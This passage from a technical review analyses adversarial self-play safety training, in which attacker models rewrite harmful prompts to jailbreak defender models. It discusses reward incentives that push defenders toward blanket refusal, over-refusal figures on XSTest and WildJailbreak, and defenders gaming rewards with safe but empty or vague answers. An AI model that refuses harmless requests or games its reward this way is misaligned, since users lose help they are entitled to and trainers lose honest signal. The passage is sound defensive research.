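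People could look for errors the judges share by reading, in full, a random sample of the answers that every judge had passed. If they read 300 and found none harmful, they could be 95 per cent confident that fewer than about 1 per cent of all such answers were harmful. Yu and colleagues' evaluation was entirely automated, so it provides no such bound for DACE.

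## Collapse toward blanket refusal

Every judge scores a refusal as safe, so a defender that refused everything would also pass a second judge, or a human check for harmful answers. *Over-refusal* means declining harmless requests, and *blanket refusal* is the extreme case of declining nearly everything. Researchers track both through *benign compliance*, the share of harmless requests a model answers, which they usually measure on harmless requests that look harmful. Most of the systems described so far include some protection against over-refusal, but several of them still over-refuse.

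### When refusing pays

Suppose the attacker disguises its prompts so well that the defender can't tell harmful ones from benign ones, although the judge still can. The defender then has to treat them all alike. If a share *p* of the prompts is harmful, Self-RedTeam's harmlessness term *h* and refusal term *f* give it these average rewards:

$$\text{refuse everything: } h+f(2p-1),\qquad \text{answer everything: } (h+f)(1-2p).$$

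Refusing everything is better when

$$p>\frac{f}{h+2f},$$

which is one-third if *h* and *f* are equal. The threshold is below one-half because refusing a benign prompt still earns the harmlessness term. A needless refusal costs the defender 2*f* compared with answering, while a harmful answer costs 2*h* + 2*f* compared with refusing. With MAGIC's values those costs are 1 and 3, and the threshold is one-quarter.

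The defender can also give a safe but empty answer that the judge doesn't label as a refusal. This earns the harmlessness term every time and loses the refusal term only on harmful prompts, for an average of *h* + *f*(1 − 2*p*). With *h* and *f* both equal to 1, the averages are:

| Share of prompts that are harmful | Refuse everything | Answer everything | Empty answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.2 | 1.6 | 1.8 |
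| 30% | 0.6 | 0.8 | 1.4 |
| 50% | 1.0 | 0.0 | 1.0 |
| 70% | 1.4 | −0.8 | 0.6 |

Empty answers beat full answers whenever any prompts are harmful, and they beat refusals when fewer than half are. A defender that can't tell harmful prompts from harmless ones therefore never does best by giving full answers. Half of the seeds in Self-RedTeam are harmful, so faithful rewriting puts *p*, the share of harmful prompts, at one-half, where refusals and empty answers tie. A zero-sum attacker would also choose this mix, because it minimizes the best average reward such a defender can get. That minimum is 1, while a defender that can tell the prompts apart averages 2.

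A low threshold can be reasonable. A developer who considers a harmful answer ten times as bad as a needless refusal should want the defender to refuse whenever *p* exceeds one in eleven. But *p* may be far higher in training than in use, which can make the defender refuse too often. Suppose half the prompts in some style are harmful during training, but only one in a hundred is harmful among real users. With equal weights, the defender learns to refuse them all, which would earn an average reward of 0.02 in use, while answering them all would earn 1.96.

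GRPO moves the threshold because its group normalisation removes the difference in scale between those two penalties. A harmful prompt pushes the defender toward refusal as strongly as a benign prompt pushes it toward answering, so the more common kind of prompt determines which way the defender moves. If every answer is either a refusal or full compliance, the threshold is one-half regardless of *h* and *f*. A developer who wants a less cautious defender would have to change the mix of prompts instead of the reward. Self-RedTeam's batch-wide normalisation preserves the difference in scale, so the original formula still applies to it.

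Self-RedTeam's judge labels the rewritten prompt, which the defender also sees, so a good enough defender could learn which prompts the judge considers harmful. In MAGIC, the refusal term depends on the original seed, which the defender can't see, so even a skilled defender can't always tell whether it should refuse. If a full answer to an ambiguous prompt is harmless, the defender should refuse only when more than half of the prompt's occurrences come from harmful seeds. The attacker controls that share, so it could teach the defender to refuse innocent text by rewriting harmful seeds into milder prompts, which MAGIC's reward gives it some reason to do.

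### Why the defender stays there

A group of identical refusals gives GRPO no gradient, for the reason given in the section on weak attackers. Changing the baseline helps very little. Suppose a single number sets the defender's log-odds of answering a benign prompt, *q* is the resulting probability, and Δ is the extra reward for answering. The average policy-gradient update is then proportional to

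$$q(1-q)\,\Delta.$$

The expected policy gradient is 250 times smaller when the defender answers 0.1 per cent of the time than when it answers half the time. Reaching 50 per cent would take about 76 times as long from 0.1 per cent as from 10 per cent. With groups of four, GRPO's normalisation only reduces the factor of 250 to about 230.

Benign prompts are therefore most useful early, while the defender still answers some and refuses others. Markasserithodi and colleagues left them out of CHASE's reinforcement learning stage because the starting model already answered them well and they produced almost no gradient. But once the defender began to refuse harmless requests, the same prompts would have produced groups containing both answers and refusals, which would have pushed it back toward answering.

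CHASE instead trained a small adapter and kept the original weights frozen, which its designers expected to preserve helpfulness. But the adapter changes the output of the whole model. After both training stages, the defender's score on MT-Bench, a conversation test marked out of 10, had fallen from 7.42 to 5.50, with the largest losses in subjects such as mathematics and science. The paper describes the ratio of benign to harmful examples in the supervised stage as one-to-one, but the data was split equally among refusals of rewritten attacks, refusals of plain harmful requests and helpful answers, so refusals outnumbered helpful answers two to one.

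### How far defenders have gone

In Liu and colleagues' results, Llama-3.1-8B ranges from mildly cautious to refusing almost everything, depending on the method and the test. The last column below subtracts attack success from benign compliance on WildJailbreak, as a rough measure of how well a defender distinguishes harmful prompts from benign ones. A model that refuses everything scores zero, as does one that complies with everything. The other figures are percentages.

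| Defender | WildJailbreak, benign compliance | XSTest, benign compliance | WildJailbreak, attack success | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 98.4 | 92.4 | 67.5 | 30.9 |
| Self-play without private reasoning | 52.8 | 98.5 | 2.4 | 50.4 |
| Self-play with private reasoning | 85.2 | 96.7 | 14.0 | 71.2 |
| The same, with added supervised training | 93.6 | 94.9 | 21.4 | 72.2 |
| Latent adversarial training | 82.4 | 0.4 | 13.8 | 68.6 |

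Latent adversarial training disturbs the defender's internal activations, without using an attacker model, and trains the defender to behave safely anyway. The resulting model complied with only one of XSTest's 250 harmless questions but answered most of WildJailbreak's disguised harmless prompts. A model trained by self-play without private reasoning did the opposite, refusing nearly half of the disguised harmless prompts and almost none of the plain ones. Paulus and colleagues call refusals triggered by alarming words lexical over-refusal and those triggered by a jailbreak-like structure structural over-refusal. A developer who ran only one of the two tests could miss severe over-refusal of the other kind.

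Liu and colleagues credit private reasoning with raising benign compliance from 52.8 to 93.6 per cent, but the second figure also reflects supervised training. Reasoning alone accounts for about 32 points of the 41-point gain. The effect is larger for the Llama model whose refusals had been removed beforehand. Self-play without reasoning cut that model's benign compliance from 99.2 to 47.0 per cent, while self-play with reasoning left it at 91.8. Since this model refused almost nothing at the start, training must have created the refusals. Reasoning made little difference to the two larger Qwen models, whose compliance was at least 94 per cent either way.

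In Self-RedTeam, refusal can also spread to the attacker, because it shares weights with the defender. Liu and colleagues sampled thousands of rewriting attempts and found that Llama attackers refused 25 per cent of them, compared with about 0.1 per cent or less for Qwen attackers. An attacker that refuses to rewrite benign seeds gives the defender less practice at answering suspicious but innocent requests. This can't be the whole reason Llama over-refuses, because AdvGame's Llama defender also over-refuses, even though its attacker has separate weights and had its refusals removed.

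Paulus and colleagues tested their own Llama defenders and some published alternatives, with GPT-4o as the judge:

| Defender | WildJailbreak, benign compliance | XSTest, benign compliance | WildJailbreak, attack success | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 98.8 | 84.4 | 58.6 | 40.2 |
| AdvGame with DPO | 69.9 | 88.0 | 6.4 | 63.5 |
| AdvGame with IPO | 78.8 | 89.6 | 6.3 | 72.5 |
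| AdvGame with GRPO | 45.6 | 80.8 | 1.5 | 44.1 |
| LifelongSA | 11.2 | 59.2 | 0.1 | 11.1 |
| Latent adversarial training | 68.0 | 62.0 | 5.8 | 62.2 |

LifelongSA comes closest to blanket refusal. It trains an attacker and a defender in turn for two rounds, each on its own best outputs while the other is frozen. Almost no attack works against the defender, but it also refuses nearly nine in ten of the benign prompts. The difference of 11.1 is well below the untrained model's 40.2, so training seems to have made the defender both more cautious and worse at telling harmful prompts from benign ones. The comparison is slightly inexact because LifelongSA starts from Llama 3 rather than Llama 3.1, though Paulus and colleagues note that the two behave similarly on most tests.

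The released Llama 3 model with latent adversarial training complied with 62 per cent of the XSTest questions here. Liu and colleagues measured 0.4 per cent compliance for their Llama 3.1 version and 55.2 per cent for a Qwen version. The near-total collapse occurred in one training run, so it should not be read as typical of the method.

In the AdvGame rows, the lowest attack success rate comes with the lowest benign compliance. With GRPO, the Llama defender blocked almost every attack but refused more than half of the benign prompts. GRPO does not always have this effect, since AdvGame's Qwen defender trained with it still had 93.6 per cent compliance.

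Besides the fictional framings described earlier, CHASE's defender refused 76 per cent of the XSTest questions that used figurative language and 72 per cent of those about a harmless target. Neither category requires fiction, so the defender had probably learned to react to alarming words as well as to stories.

AdvGRPO's defender stayed more useful. With the larger attacker, its compliance on WildJailbreak fell by about 10 points, but the success rate of attacks against it fell by about 65 points, so the difference between the two rose from 13.3 to 67.6.

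### Making refusals costly

Benign seeds are the basic remedy because they lower *p* and reduce the reward for blanket refusal. Rewarding the attacker for causing needless refusals also trains it to find the benign requests that the defender handles worst, which the defender then trains on.

The drawback of this incentive is that as the attacker gets better at making innocent requests look harmful, the defender finds it harder to tell them from harmful ones, which is the condition under which refusing everything is rewarded. The incentive works only if the defender learns to distinguish the two faster than the attacker learns to make them harder to distinguish.

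Preventing over-refusal also depends on the attacker finding the right benign prompts, which AdvGame's Llama attacker may not have done. Its defender complied with benign prompts more often in training than in validation, where the prompts came from WildJailbreak. Paulus and colleagues suggest adding ready-made benign prompts that are built like jailbreaks, which they left out to study the attacker and defender on their own. Adding them should reduce refusals of such prompts, but it would make WildJailbreak a less independent test of the problem.

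Supervised training on ordinary answers can get a defender that refuses almost everything to answer again, even when policy gradients can't. Training the model to imitate an answer produces an update proportional to 1 − *q*, where *q* is the probability that the model answers, so the update is close to its maximum when the model almost never answers. Liu and colleagues mixed in 30,000 such examples, half of them answers to benign WildJailbreak requests and half from HelpSteer3, a general collection.

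Compared with self-play alone, this raised benign compliance on WildJailbreak by 1.4 to 8.4 points for four of the five models. For the Llama model with its refusals removed, compliance fell from 91.8 to 80.6 per cent. The attack success rate moved in the same direction as compliance in all five cases, so part of the effect was a change in caution rather than better judgement. The choice of examples also matters, since CHASE's everyday instructions did not prevent its refusals on XSTest.

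AdvGRPO has a separate helpfulness score that depends on how relevant and detailed an answer is. An empty answer therefore earns almost as little as a refusal, which closes the loophole in Self-RedTeam's reward. Bullwinkel and colleagues address another loophole, in which the defender might escape the judge by switching languages. They set the reward to zero if more than 30 per cent of the letters in an answer to an English request are non-Latin.

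Because AdvGRPO normalises each group separately, the size of the helpfulness score has little effect on the balance between caution and helpfulness. The trainer can still control that balance with the share of benign requests in each batch and a weight on each type of reward. Doubling the weight on helpfulness has roughly the same effect on the average update as doubling the number of benign groups.

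In agent work, GPT-Red's reward for finishing the original task also discourages blanket refusal without a separate test for over-refusal, because a defender that refused everything would fail every task.

**Safe partial answers.** AdvGame's rubric ranks safe redirection above flat refusal, so the defender has a better option than refusing even when a request is clearly harmful. CHASE encourages redirection less strongly. Its reward for a refusal includes a bonus for steering the user toward something constructive, but the bonus is at most 0.135 out of 1, and an answer that its classifier does not count as a refusal earns nothing.

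Rewarding partial answers could replace blanket refusal with blanket vagueness. AdvGame instructs its judge to reward deflection on harmful seeds, however innocent the request looks. In the instructions' worked example, a recipe for chocolate cake scores 0 and a vague description of the ingredients scores 6. A defender that couldn't recognise benign requests might learn to answer them all vaguely, and a test that counted only outright refusals would miss it. Tests of general usefulness, such as Arena-Hard, are a better check. Llama's Arena-Hard score rose from 33.6 to 41.0 after AdvGame training with DPO, so the vagueness had not spread to ordinary requests.

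### A partner instead of an opponent

*The Alignment Waltz* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) introduces WaltzRL, which trains the defender alongside a second model that helps it. The defender, called the *conversation agent*, answers the user. A *feedback agent* reads the answer, reasons privately, and sets two flags, one for unsafe content and one for over-refusal. If it raises either flag, it also writes advice, and the conversation agent revises its answer. Both agents start from Llama-3.1-8B, and the experiments allow one revision.

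The conversation agent earns 1 for an answer that is neither unsafe nor a needless refusal, and 0 otherwise. The feedback agent's reward is

$$\alpha\,\ell\,(r_{\text{after}}-r_{\text{before}})+\lambda\,\ell+\gamma\,m,$$

where $r_{\text{before}}$ and $r_{\text{after}}$ are the conversation agent's rewards for its original and revised answers, ℓ is 1 if both flags match the judge's labels and 0 otherwise, and *m* is 1 if the output has the right format. Suppose the user asks how to steal someone's heart and the conversation agent refuses. If the feedback agent flags the over-refusal and explains the figure of speech, and the revised answer is a good one, it earns the full α + λ + γ.

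The feedback agent first trains against a frozen conversation agent, and then both train together with λ set to zero. By then most first answers are already good, so continuing to reward correct flags could teach the feedback agent to approve everything.

WaltzRL and the comparison systems gave these results, in per cent:

| System | Attack success, WildJailbreak | Over-refusal, OR-Bench |
|---|---|---|
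| Original model | 39.0 | 45.3 |
| Original model with a safety filter | 16.0 | 48.7 |
| Both roles, without training | 19.4 | 18.3 |
| Conversation agent trained alone | 13.2 | 11.9 |
| WaltzRL | 4.6 | 9.9 |

The filter, Llama Guard 4, can only turn answers into refusals, so it makes over-refusal worse. Training the conversation agent with the same reward but without a feedback agent achieves 33.4 points of WaltzRL's 35.4-point improvement in over-refusal. The feedback agent contributes more to safety. The training prompts also included borderline requests from a larger collection in OR-Bench, the benchmark used in the last column. On the benign prompts of FORTRESS, which was not used in training, over-refusal fell only from 6.0 to 5.4 per cent, though it had little room to fall.

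Another comparison shows that it is hard to stop a model from over-refusing with instructions alone. Zhang and colleagues used a template sentence, based on the judge's correct labels, to tell the original model either to avoid unsafe content or to stop over-refusing. Average attack success fell from 26.5 to 7.0 per cent, but OR-Bench over-refusal fell only from 45.3 to 28.2 per cent. They conclude that a model needs to be given reasons before it will write something that looks risky, and that the trained feedback agent supplies them.

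Training both agents together also reduced over-refusal, which was 22.4 per cent on OR-Bench when the conversation agent stayed frozen throughout. Rewarding the feedback agent for the quality of the revised answer, instead of for the improvement, lowered over-refusal further, to 6.9 per cent, but raised average attack success from 3.7 to 8.4 per cent. The improvement term therefore seems to favour safety over compliance.

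Zhang and colleagues intend that term to penalise advice that makes an answer worse, but multiplying it by ℓ cancels the penalty. Only a good answer can get worse, and if the flags on a good answer are correct, it isn't revised, while if they are wrong, ℓ is zero. In the second stage, where λ is also zero, the feedback agent loses no reward for needless advice. This may be why it intervened on 43.1 per cent of OR-Bench prompts after that stage, up from 29.9 per cent before, even though the conversation agent was improving. On AlpacaEval's general requests, it intervened only 6.7 per cent of the time.

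WaltzRL trains on a fixed set of attacks, so its results don't show whether its two agents would hold up against an attacker that was also learning. Its reward also gives a vague but safe reply the full 1 on any prompt, so the conversation agent could score well with empty answers. Scores on general benchmarks changed little after training, which suggests that the agent did not do this much.

### Unsolvable tasks and regret

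A similar problem can arise outside language modelling when an adversary designs the tasks another model trains on. In *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design* (2020), Michael Dennis and colleagues train one model to design mazes and another to solve them. If the designer's reward is the negative of the solver's, the designer does best by walling off the goal. This makes the maze unsolvable, so the solver learns nothing from it.

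Their method, PAIRED, adds a second solver, the *antagonist*, and calls the original solver the *protagonist*. The designer's reward is the *regret*, or the gap between their scores *U* on a maze θ:

$$\text{regret}(\theta)=U_\theta(\text{antagonist})-U_\theta(\text{protagonist}).$$

Neither solver earns any reward in an impossible maze, so the designer earns none either. The designer does best with mazes that the antagonist can solve and the protagonist can't yet, and these tend to get harder as the protagonist improves. Protagonists trained this way did better in complex unfamiliar mazes than those trained on random mazes or against a purely adversarial designer. If all three models reach an equilibrium, the protagonist has the smallest possible worst-case regret. As in the two-player case, training isn't guaranteed to reach an equilibrium.

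Regret applies only partly to red teaming. A defender can always refuse a harmful prompt safely, so no harmful prompt is impossible in the way a walled-off maze is. The nearest equivalent is a set of prompts whose intent no defender could infer. With equal weights and an even mix, a zero-sum attacker averages at least −1 on such prompts and −2 on prompts the defender handles correctly, so it gains by writing ambiguous prompts. If the attacker's reward were the regret between two defenders, it would average zero against two equally confused defenders, the same as against two that handled every prompt correctly. It would earn 2 for a benign prompt that one defender answered and the other refused.

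The same property is a serious flaw for harmful seeds, because an attack that breaks both defenders equally has zero regret, and developers most need to find attacks of this kind. Two defenders that started as copies of one model would probably share many such weaknesses, as KataGo's copies did. A developer could instead keep the ordinary reward for harmful seeds and use regret only for benign ones.

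The antagonist requiring the least compute for benign seeds would be a frozen copy of the defender's starting model. The attacker would be rewarded for a refusal only if the starting model had given a good, harmless answer to the same prompt. This would require one extra answer per benign prompt and would filter out gibberish and other requests that nobody could answer well. It would not discourage ambiguous prompts, though, because the untrained Llama complies with most harmful prompts as well as nearly all benign ones. The model would therefore score well on the benign half of an ambiguous set without being able to tell the halves apart. Removing the attacker's incentive to write ambiguous prompts requires an antagonist that can distinguish harmful requests from benign ones, which the defender is still learning to do.

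## Update rules and schedules that steady training

The remedies described so far change the rewards or the opponents. A developer can also leave the game as it is and change how each model is trained, by choosing which weights generate the training samples, how scores become updates, when each model is updated, and whether the attacker and defender share weights. One of these choices had the largest effect on robustness in the ablations by Paulus and colleagues.

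### Sampling from an average of recent weights

In ordinary on-policy training, the latest weights write every prompt and answer. AdvGame keeps a second copy of each model, whose weights are an exponential moving average of the trained ones:

$$\bar\theta_{t+1}=d\,\bar\theta_t+(1-d)\,\theta_{t+1},\qquad d=0.95.$$

The averaged attacker writes the prompts and the averaged defender answers them, but the gradient updates the latest weights. With *d* at 0.95, the average trails the latest weights by about 19 steps. (The formula printed in the paper puts the 0.95 on the newest weights, which would leave a lag of a twentieth of a step. Paulus and colleagues call 0.95 a decay rate, though, and so short a lag could hardly have much effect.)

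When the samples came from the latest weights instead of the averaged ones, attack success against the Qwen defender rose from 8.5 to 49.5 per cent on WildJailbreak and from 4.7 to 19.9 per cent on HarmBench. Attack success against the untrained model was 69.6 per cent on WildJailbreak, so training without averaging achieved only about a third of the improvement seen with it. Helpfulness on Arena-Hard barely changed. Each figure comes from one run, but even if the run without averaging varied as much as AdvGRPO's least consistent recipe, the 41-point gap would be more than twice the typical chance difference. In a small sweep, changing the decay rate made little difference.

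Paulus and colleagues suggest that on-policy training overfits to recent changes and that averaging smooths them out. Another possible explanation is that AdvGame also returns the averaged models at the end of training, so the comparison changes both the source of the samples and the weights that are tested. Averaging the last few dozen steps would remove some noise from the final model even if training itself were identical. An experimenter could separate the two effects with little extra work by keeping an average of the weights during an on-policy run, never sampling from it, and testing it at the end.

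### How far the Nash analogy goes

The averaging comes from Nash mirror descent, or Nash-MD, which Rémi Munos and colleagues published in 2024 in *Nash Learning from Human Feedback*. (Munos is also an author of AdvGame.) In Nash-MD, a policy competes against another version of itself, and a judge picks the better answer. The opponent at each step is a geometric mixture of the current policy and a fixed reference:

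$$\pi_t^{\alpha}(y\mid x)\propto \pi_t(y\mid x)^{\alpha}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)^{1-\alpha}.$$

The KL penalty in that step also pulls the policy towards the mixture. When policies are tables of probabilities, the last iterate provably converges to the equilibrium of the penalised game.

Sampling from the mixture would require summing over every possible answer. Munos and colleagues therefore proposed two approximations, a token-by-token mixture and a moving average of the weights. Paulus and colleagues chose the moving average because current sampling software doesn't support the token-by-token mixture.

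The moving average leaves out an important part of the method. The geometric mixture always gives the reference the same share, whereas the moving average starts at the reference and forgets it. After 100 steps at a decay of 0.95, the starting weights make up only 0.6 per cent of the average. The two-number game from the section on cycles shows why this matters. Here both players move at once with a learning rate of 0.1, starting at distance 1 from the equilibrium, and nothing bounds *x* and *y*:

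| Rule for each step | Distance after 100 steps |
|---|---|
| Respond to the current opponent | 1.64 |
| Respond to a moving average of the opponent, *d* = 0.95 | about 20 |
| Respond to a forecast of the opponent's next position | 0.61 |
| Mix both players 5 per cent towards a reference at the equilibrium, then respond | 0.01 |

Responding to an out-of-date opponent makes the cycling much worse, because each player keeps pushing in a direction that is no longer useful. The last rule converges because it pulls the players towards a fixed reference, much as a KL penalty does. AdvGame also has a KL penalty, so it has some damping, but the toy game gives no reason to attribute that damping to averaging. AdvGame's gain may instead come from averaging out sampling noise, which the toy game doesn't have.

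A second gap between Nash-MD and AdvGame is that Nash-MD's proof covers a symmetric game between two versions of one policy, while AdvGame's attacker and defender have different roles. Paulus and colleagues handle this by giving each model its own symmetric game, in which it competes with a copy of itself while the other model plays its equilibrium policy. That policy is unknown, so they substitute the current averaged model as a best guess, but the proof doesn't cover this substitution. They derive the scheme for the IPO version of AdvGame and extend the averaging to the DPO version by analogy.

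AdvGame also takes a step in the opposite direction, closer to the table's third rule. When the judge compares two attacks, it uses the defender's better answer to each, so the attacker trains against a slightly improved defender. Paulus and colleagues took the idea from "optimistic" algorithms, which respond to a prediction of the opponent's next move. They report that this change produces a slightly better defender.

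### Preference losses against GRPO

Averaging helped AdvGame's preference loss and badly hurt its GRPO version. These are the attack success rates for the Qwen defender, in per cent:

| Update rule | Judge | Samples from | WildJailbreak | HarmBench | "Do Anything Now" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | Side by side | Averaged weights | 8.5 | 4.7 | 10.3 |
| DPO | Side by side | Latest weights | 49.5 | 19.9 | 25.0 |
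| DPO | Separate scores | Averaged weights | 30.8 | 14.1 | 20.7 |
| GRPO | Separate scores | Latest weights | 22.3 | 14.9 | 31.7 |
| GRPO | Separate scores | Averaged weights | 55.6 | 33.6 | 63.7 |

The reason lies in how each rule uses a sample. For a winning answer $y_w$ and a losing answer $y_l$, the DPO loss is $-\log\sigma(m)$, where σ is the logistic function and

$$m=\beta\left[\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w\mid x)}-\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}\right].$$

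This formula doesn't depend on which model wrote the two answers, so a pair generated with slightly older weights is still valid training data about which answer is better.

GRPO estimates the gradient of the current model's average reward, so the trainer has to sample from the current model or reweight the samples. Samples from the averaged weights give the wrong gradient if they aren't reweighted. Reweighting them with the clipped ratio discards part of the signal, because a token stops contributing once its probability has moved more than 20 per cent in the rewarded direction from its value under the averaged weights. When trained on samples from the averaged weights, the GRPO defender ended up more vulnerable to "Do Anything Now" prompts than the untrained model, which scored 36.3 per cent.

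DPO also makes smaller updates on a pair as the model learns to prefer the winner. The weight on the pair's gradient is proportional to σ(−*m*), which starts at 0.5. With AdvGame's β of 0.1, it falls to 0.12 once the log-odds of the winner over the loser have risen by 20 relative to the reference model. GRPO's updates don't shrink in this way, because its normalisation keeps the advantages about the same size as long as the answers in a group differ at all. DPO's weight never reaches zero, however, so it can still over-optimise a pair whose winner the judge always prefers. IPO replaces the logistic loss with a squared one that, in its standard form, targets a gap of 1/(2β), or 5, and reduces the gap if it grows larger. In practice DPO and IPO did about equally well, with IPO at 7.8 per cent on WildJailbreak.

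The usual summary of these experiments, 8.5 per cent for DPO against 22.3 for GRPO, compares the first and fourth rows of the table, which differ in both the judge and the update rule. In the third and fourth rows, which both use separate scores, GRPO is better on WildJailbreak, DPO is better on "Do Anything Now", and they tie on HarmBench. On this evidence, DPO's preference loss isn't clearly safer in itself. Its advantage is that it works with averaged samples and takes side-by-side verdicts directly, both of which helped a great deal.

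The evidence against GRPO is stronger on usefulness. The Llama defender's Arena-Hard score fell from 33.6 to 20.7 after GRPO training, while DPO raised it to 41.0. The judge also differed between these runs, so the gap can't be attributed to the update rule alone.

### Was GRPO unstable?

Paulus and colleagues report that under GRPO the rewards fluctuated widely, the defender's reward stayed low, and validation performance declined. Bullwinkel and colleagues cite this finding but report that every variant of AdvGRPO they tried trained stably.

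Part of the disagreement is over what counts as stable. Bullwinkel and colleagues base their claim on the defender's helpfulness on held-out benign prompts, which stayed high in all twelve runs of their ablation. AdvGRPO's attacker never rewrites benign prompts, so changes in the attacker disturb this part of the defender's job least. The rewards did fluctuate in the run they plot, and in some variants the attack success rate against the defender differed widely between seeds.

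The setups differ in at least six ways that could matter:

| | AdvGame with GRPO | AdvGRPO | Tested? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacker at the start | No attack training | Trained to attack | Yes, in AdvGRPO |
| Order of updates | Both models together | Turns of ten steps | Only ten steps against one |
| Reward normalisation | One score per sample | Several scores, each normalised separately | Yes, in AdvGRPO |
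| Judge for the Qwen runs | Qwen2.5, 32 billion parameters | GPT-4.1 | No |
| Kind of scoring | Separate scores | Separate scores on a multiplicative rubric | Side-by-side judging, in AdvGame |
| Benign prompts | Rewritten by the attacker | Sent straight to the defender | No |

Bullwinkel and colleagues removed the attacker's training, the ten-step turns and the separate normalisation one at a time, and helpfulness did not collapse in any of these tests. So none of the three is necessary for stability as they use the term. They did not remove all three together, which would have been closer to AdvGame's setup.

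In a third case, MAGIC, Wen and colleagues use plain GRPO with one summed reward and an open classifier as judge, and their runs did not collapse. They describe the game as gradually stabilising in their own cross-play test. The later DACE experiments found that MAGIC varied by only 1.6 points between seeds on WildJailbreak. Stable GRPO therefore does not require an expensive judge or separate normalisation.

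MAGIC's judge assigns labels, however, while the judge in AdvGame's GRPO version gives each answer a numerical score. GRPO magnifies small differences in scores, so unreliable scores would do more damage than unreliable labels. Scoring answers separately also made AdvGame's DPO defender much worse (see the section on the judge). The scoring is therefore the most likely single cause of AdvGame's trouble with GRPO, though nobody has tried AdvGame with AdvGRPO's judge or AdvGRPO with AdvGame's. Paulus and colleagues acknowledge that better reward design or tuning might make GRPO work.

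### Taking turns

In the AdvGRPO variant that Bullwinkel and colleagues label "without alternating", the models still take turns, but each turn lasts one step instead of ten. The table gives attack success rates over three seeds, in per cent with standard deviations. The last column is for a different variant, which sums the reward channels before normalising them.

| Test | Full recipe | One-step turns | Summed rewards |
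|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench | 4.9 ± 1.2 | 6.0 ± 1.8 | 5.9 ± 5.0 |
| WildJailbreak | 21.8 ± 5.4 | 22.9 ± 6.6 | 30.4 ± 14.9 |
| "Do Anything Now" | 22.9 ± 5.8 | 28.2 ± 5.9 | 27.3 ± 4.3 |
| WildGuardTest | 1.9 ± 0.6 | 1.9 ± 0.5 | 2.1 ± 1.4 |

Turn length made no detectable difference. The largest gap between ten-step and one-step turns, 5.3 points on "Do Anything Now", is about 1.1 standard errors. In the two-number game, starting from *y* = 0 with a learning rate of 0.1, one-step turns keep the players at a nearly constant distance from the equilibrium, while ten-step turns make the distance vary by a factor of about 1.4. The game therefore slightly favours short turns and the measurements slightly favour long ones, but neither result is strong enough to act on.

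Theory suggests that comparing simultaneous updates with one-step turns would matter more, but that comparison is missing. In the toy game, simultaneous updates spiral outward, while one-step turns stay in a bounded orbit. The drawback of turns is that each exchange trains only one of the models, whereas in Self-RedTeam and AdvGame the same exchange can train both.

Freezing the attacker permanently is the limiting case of a long turn. Wen and colleagues tried this with MAGIC, and the result complicates the usual argument that the attacker must keep learning. Attack success on WildJailbreak was 12.7 per cent against a defender trained with a permanently frozen attacker and 19.8 per cent against one trained with a learning attacker. But the first defender was more cautious and less useful. It answered 81.2 per cent of XSTest's harmless questions, compared with 94.5 for the second, and its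 AlpacaEval win rate was 23.5 per cent, compared with 33.2. Even the frozen attacker was fairly capable, because MAGIC's attacker had already learned 20 rewriting strategies from worked examples.

Equal turns also don't reproduce the two learning rates in the theorem of Daskalakis and colleagues, where the guarantee covers only the player that learns much more slowly. AdvGRPO gives both models the same learning rate and number of steps. Its KL penalty is twice as heavy on the attacker as on the defender, so the attacker is, if anything, the more restrained model. Following the theory more closely would mean giving the attacker, say, fifty steps for each defender step. MAGIC's algorithm already has a separate turn length for each side, so the experiment would need more computation for the attacker but no new method.

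After a short warm-up, AdvGRPO lowers the learning rate along a cosine curve in co-training runs of up to 500 steps. Its rewards settle around step 500. If the schedule ends near zero, as cosine schedules usually do, both models have almost stopped changing by then, so the reward curves would flatten wherever the models happened to be. In the two-number game, a vanishing learning rate stops the players partway round their circle. Restarting from the final checkpoints at a higher learning rate would show whether the models had really settled.

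### Normalising rewards separately

AdvGRPO's attacker receives one score for breaking the defender and another for the quality of its prompt, with weights of 1 and 0.5. If a trainer adds these before normalising, the score that varies more drowns out the other. AdvGRPO instead uses Group reward-Decoupled Policy Optimization, or GDPO, which normalises each reward *c* within its group before adding:

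$$z_{c,i}=\frac{r_{c,i}-\operatorname{mean}(r_c)}{\operatorname{std}(r_c)},\qquad A_i=\operatorname{normalise}_{\text{batch}}\Big(\sum_c w_c\,z_{c,i}\Big).$$

Take four attacks on one seed, and treat them as the whole batch for the final step:

| Success score | Prompt score | Advantage, added first | Advantage, normalised first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.8 | +1.06 | +1.34 |
| 0.1 | 0.8 | −0.94 | −0.45 |
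| 0.9 | 0.7 | +0.94 | +0.45 |
| 0.1 | 0.7 | −1.06 | −1.34 |

When the trainer adds the scores before normalising them, the better prompts gain almost nothing. When GDPO normalises each score separately, prompt quality has half the influence of success, as the weights specify. This is an improvement only if the difference between 0.7 and 0.8 reflects a real difference in prompt quality, because GDPO would give judge noise the same influence.

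GDPO also helps when every attack on a seed fails. The success scores are then equal, and only prompt quality varies. Ordinary GRPO would normalise the advantages to ±1, so it would reinforce better-written prompts on this seed as strongly as successful attacks on another, whereas GDPO halves that reinforcement.

The final normalisation across the batch enlarges the defender's nonzero advantages when many groups are tied. Suppose a batch has four groups of eight answers, three groups are tied, and one contains a single harmful answer. Group normalisation gives that answer an advantage of −2.65. The three tied groups reduce the batch's standard deviation to 0.5, so the final advantage is about −5.3. This partly offsets the fading signal described in the section on weak attackers, but it also doubles the effect of a misjudged answer.

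Otherwise, GDPO changes little for the defender. Each group of the defender's answers has only one reward, for safety if the prompt is harmful or for helpfulness if it is benign, so there are no rewards to separate within a group. Any benefit to the defender has to come from this batch step or from a better-trained attacker.

The summed version had a higher average attack success rate on all four tests. Bullwinkel and colleagues describe the rise on WildJailbreak and "Do Anything Now" as sharp, but both differences are about one standard error. The wider spread on HarmBench, 5.0 points against 1.2, looks like stronger evidence. But with three runs on each side, the difference in spread would be significant in a conventional test only if one standard deviation were about six times the other.

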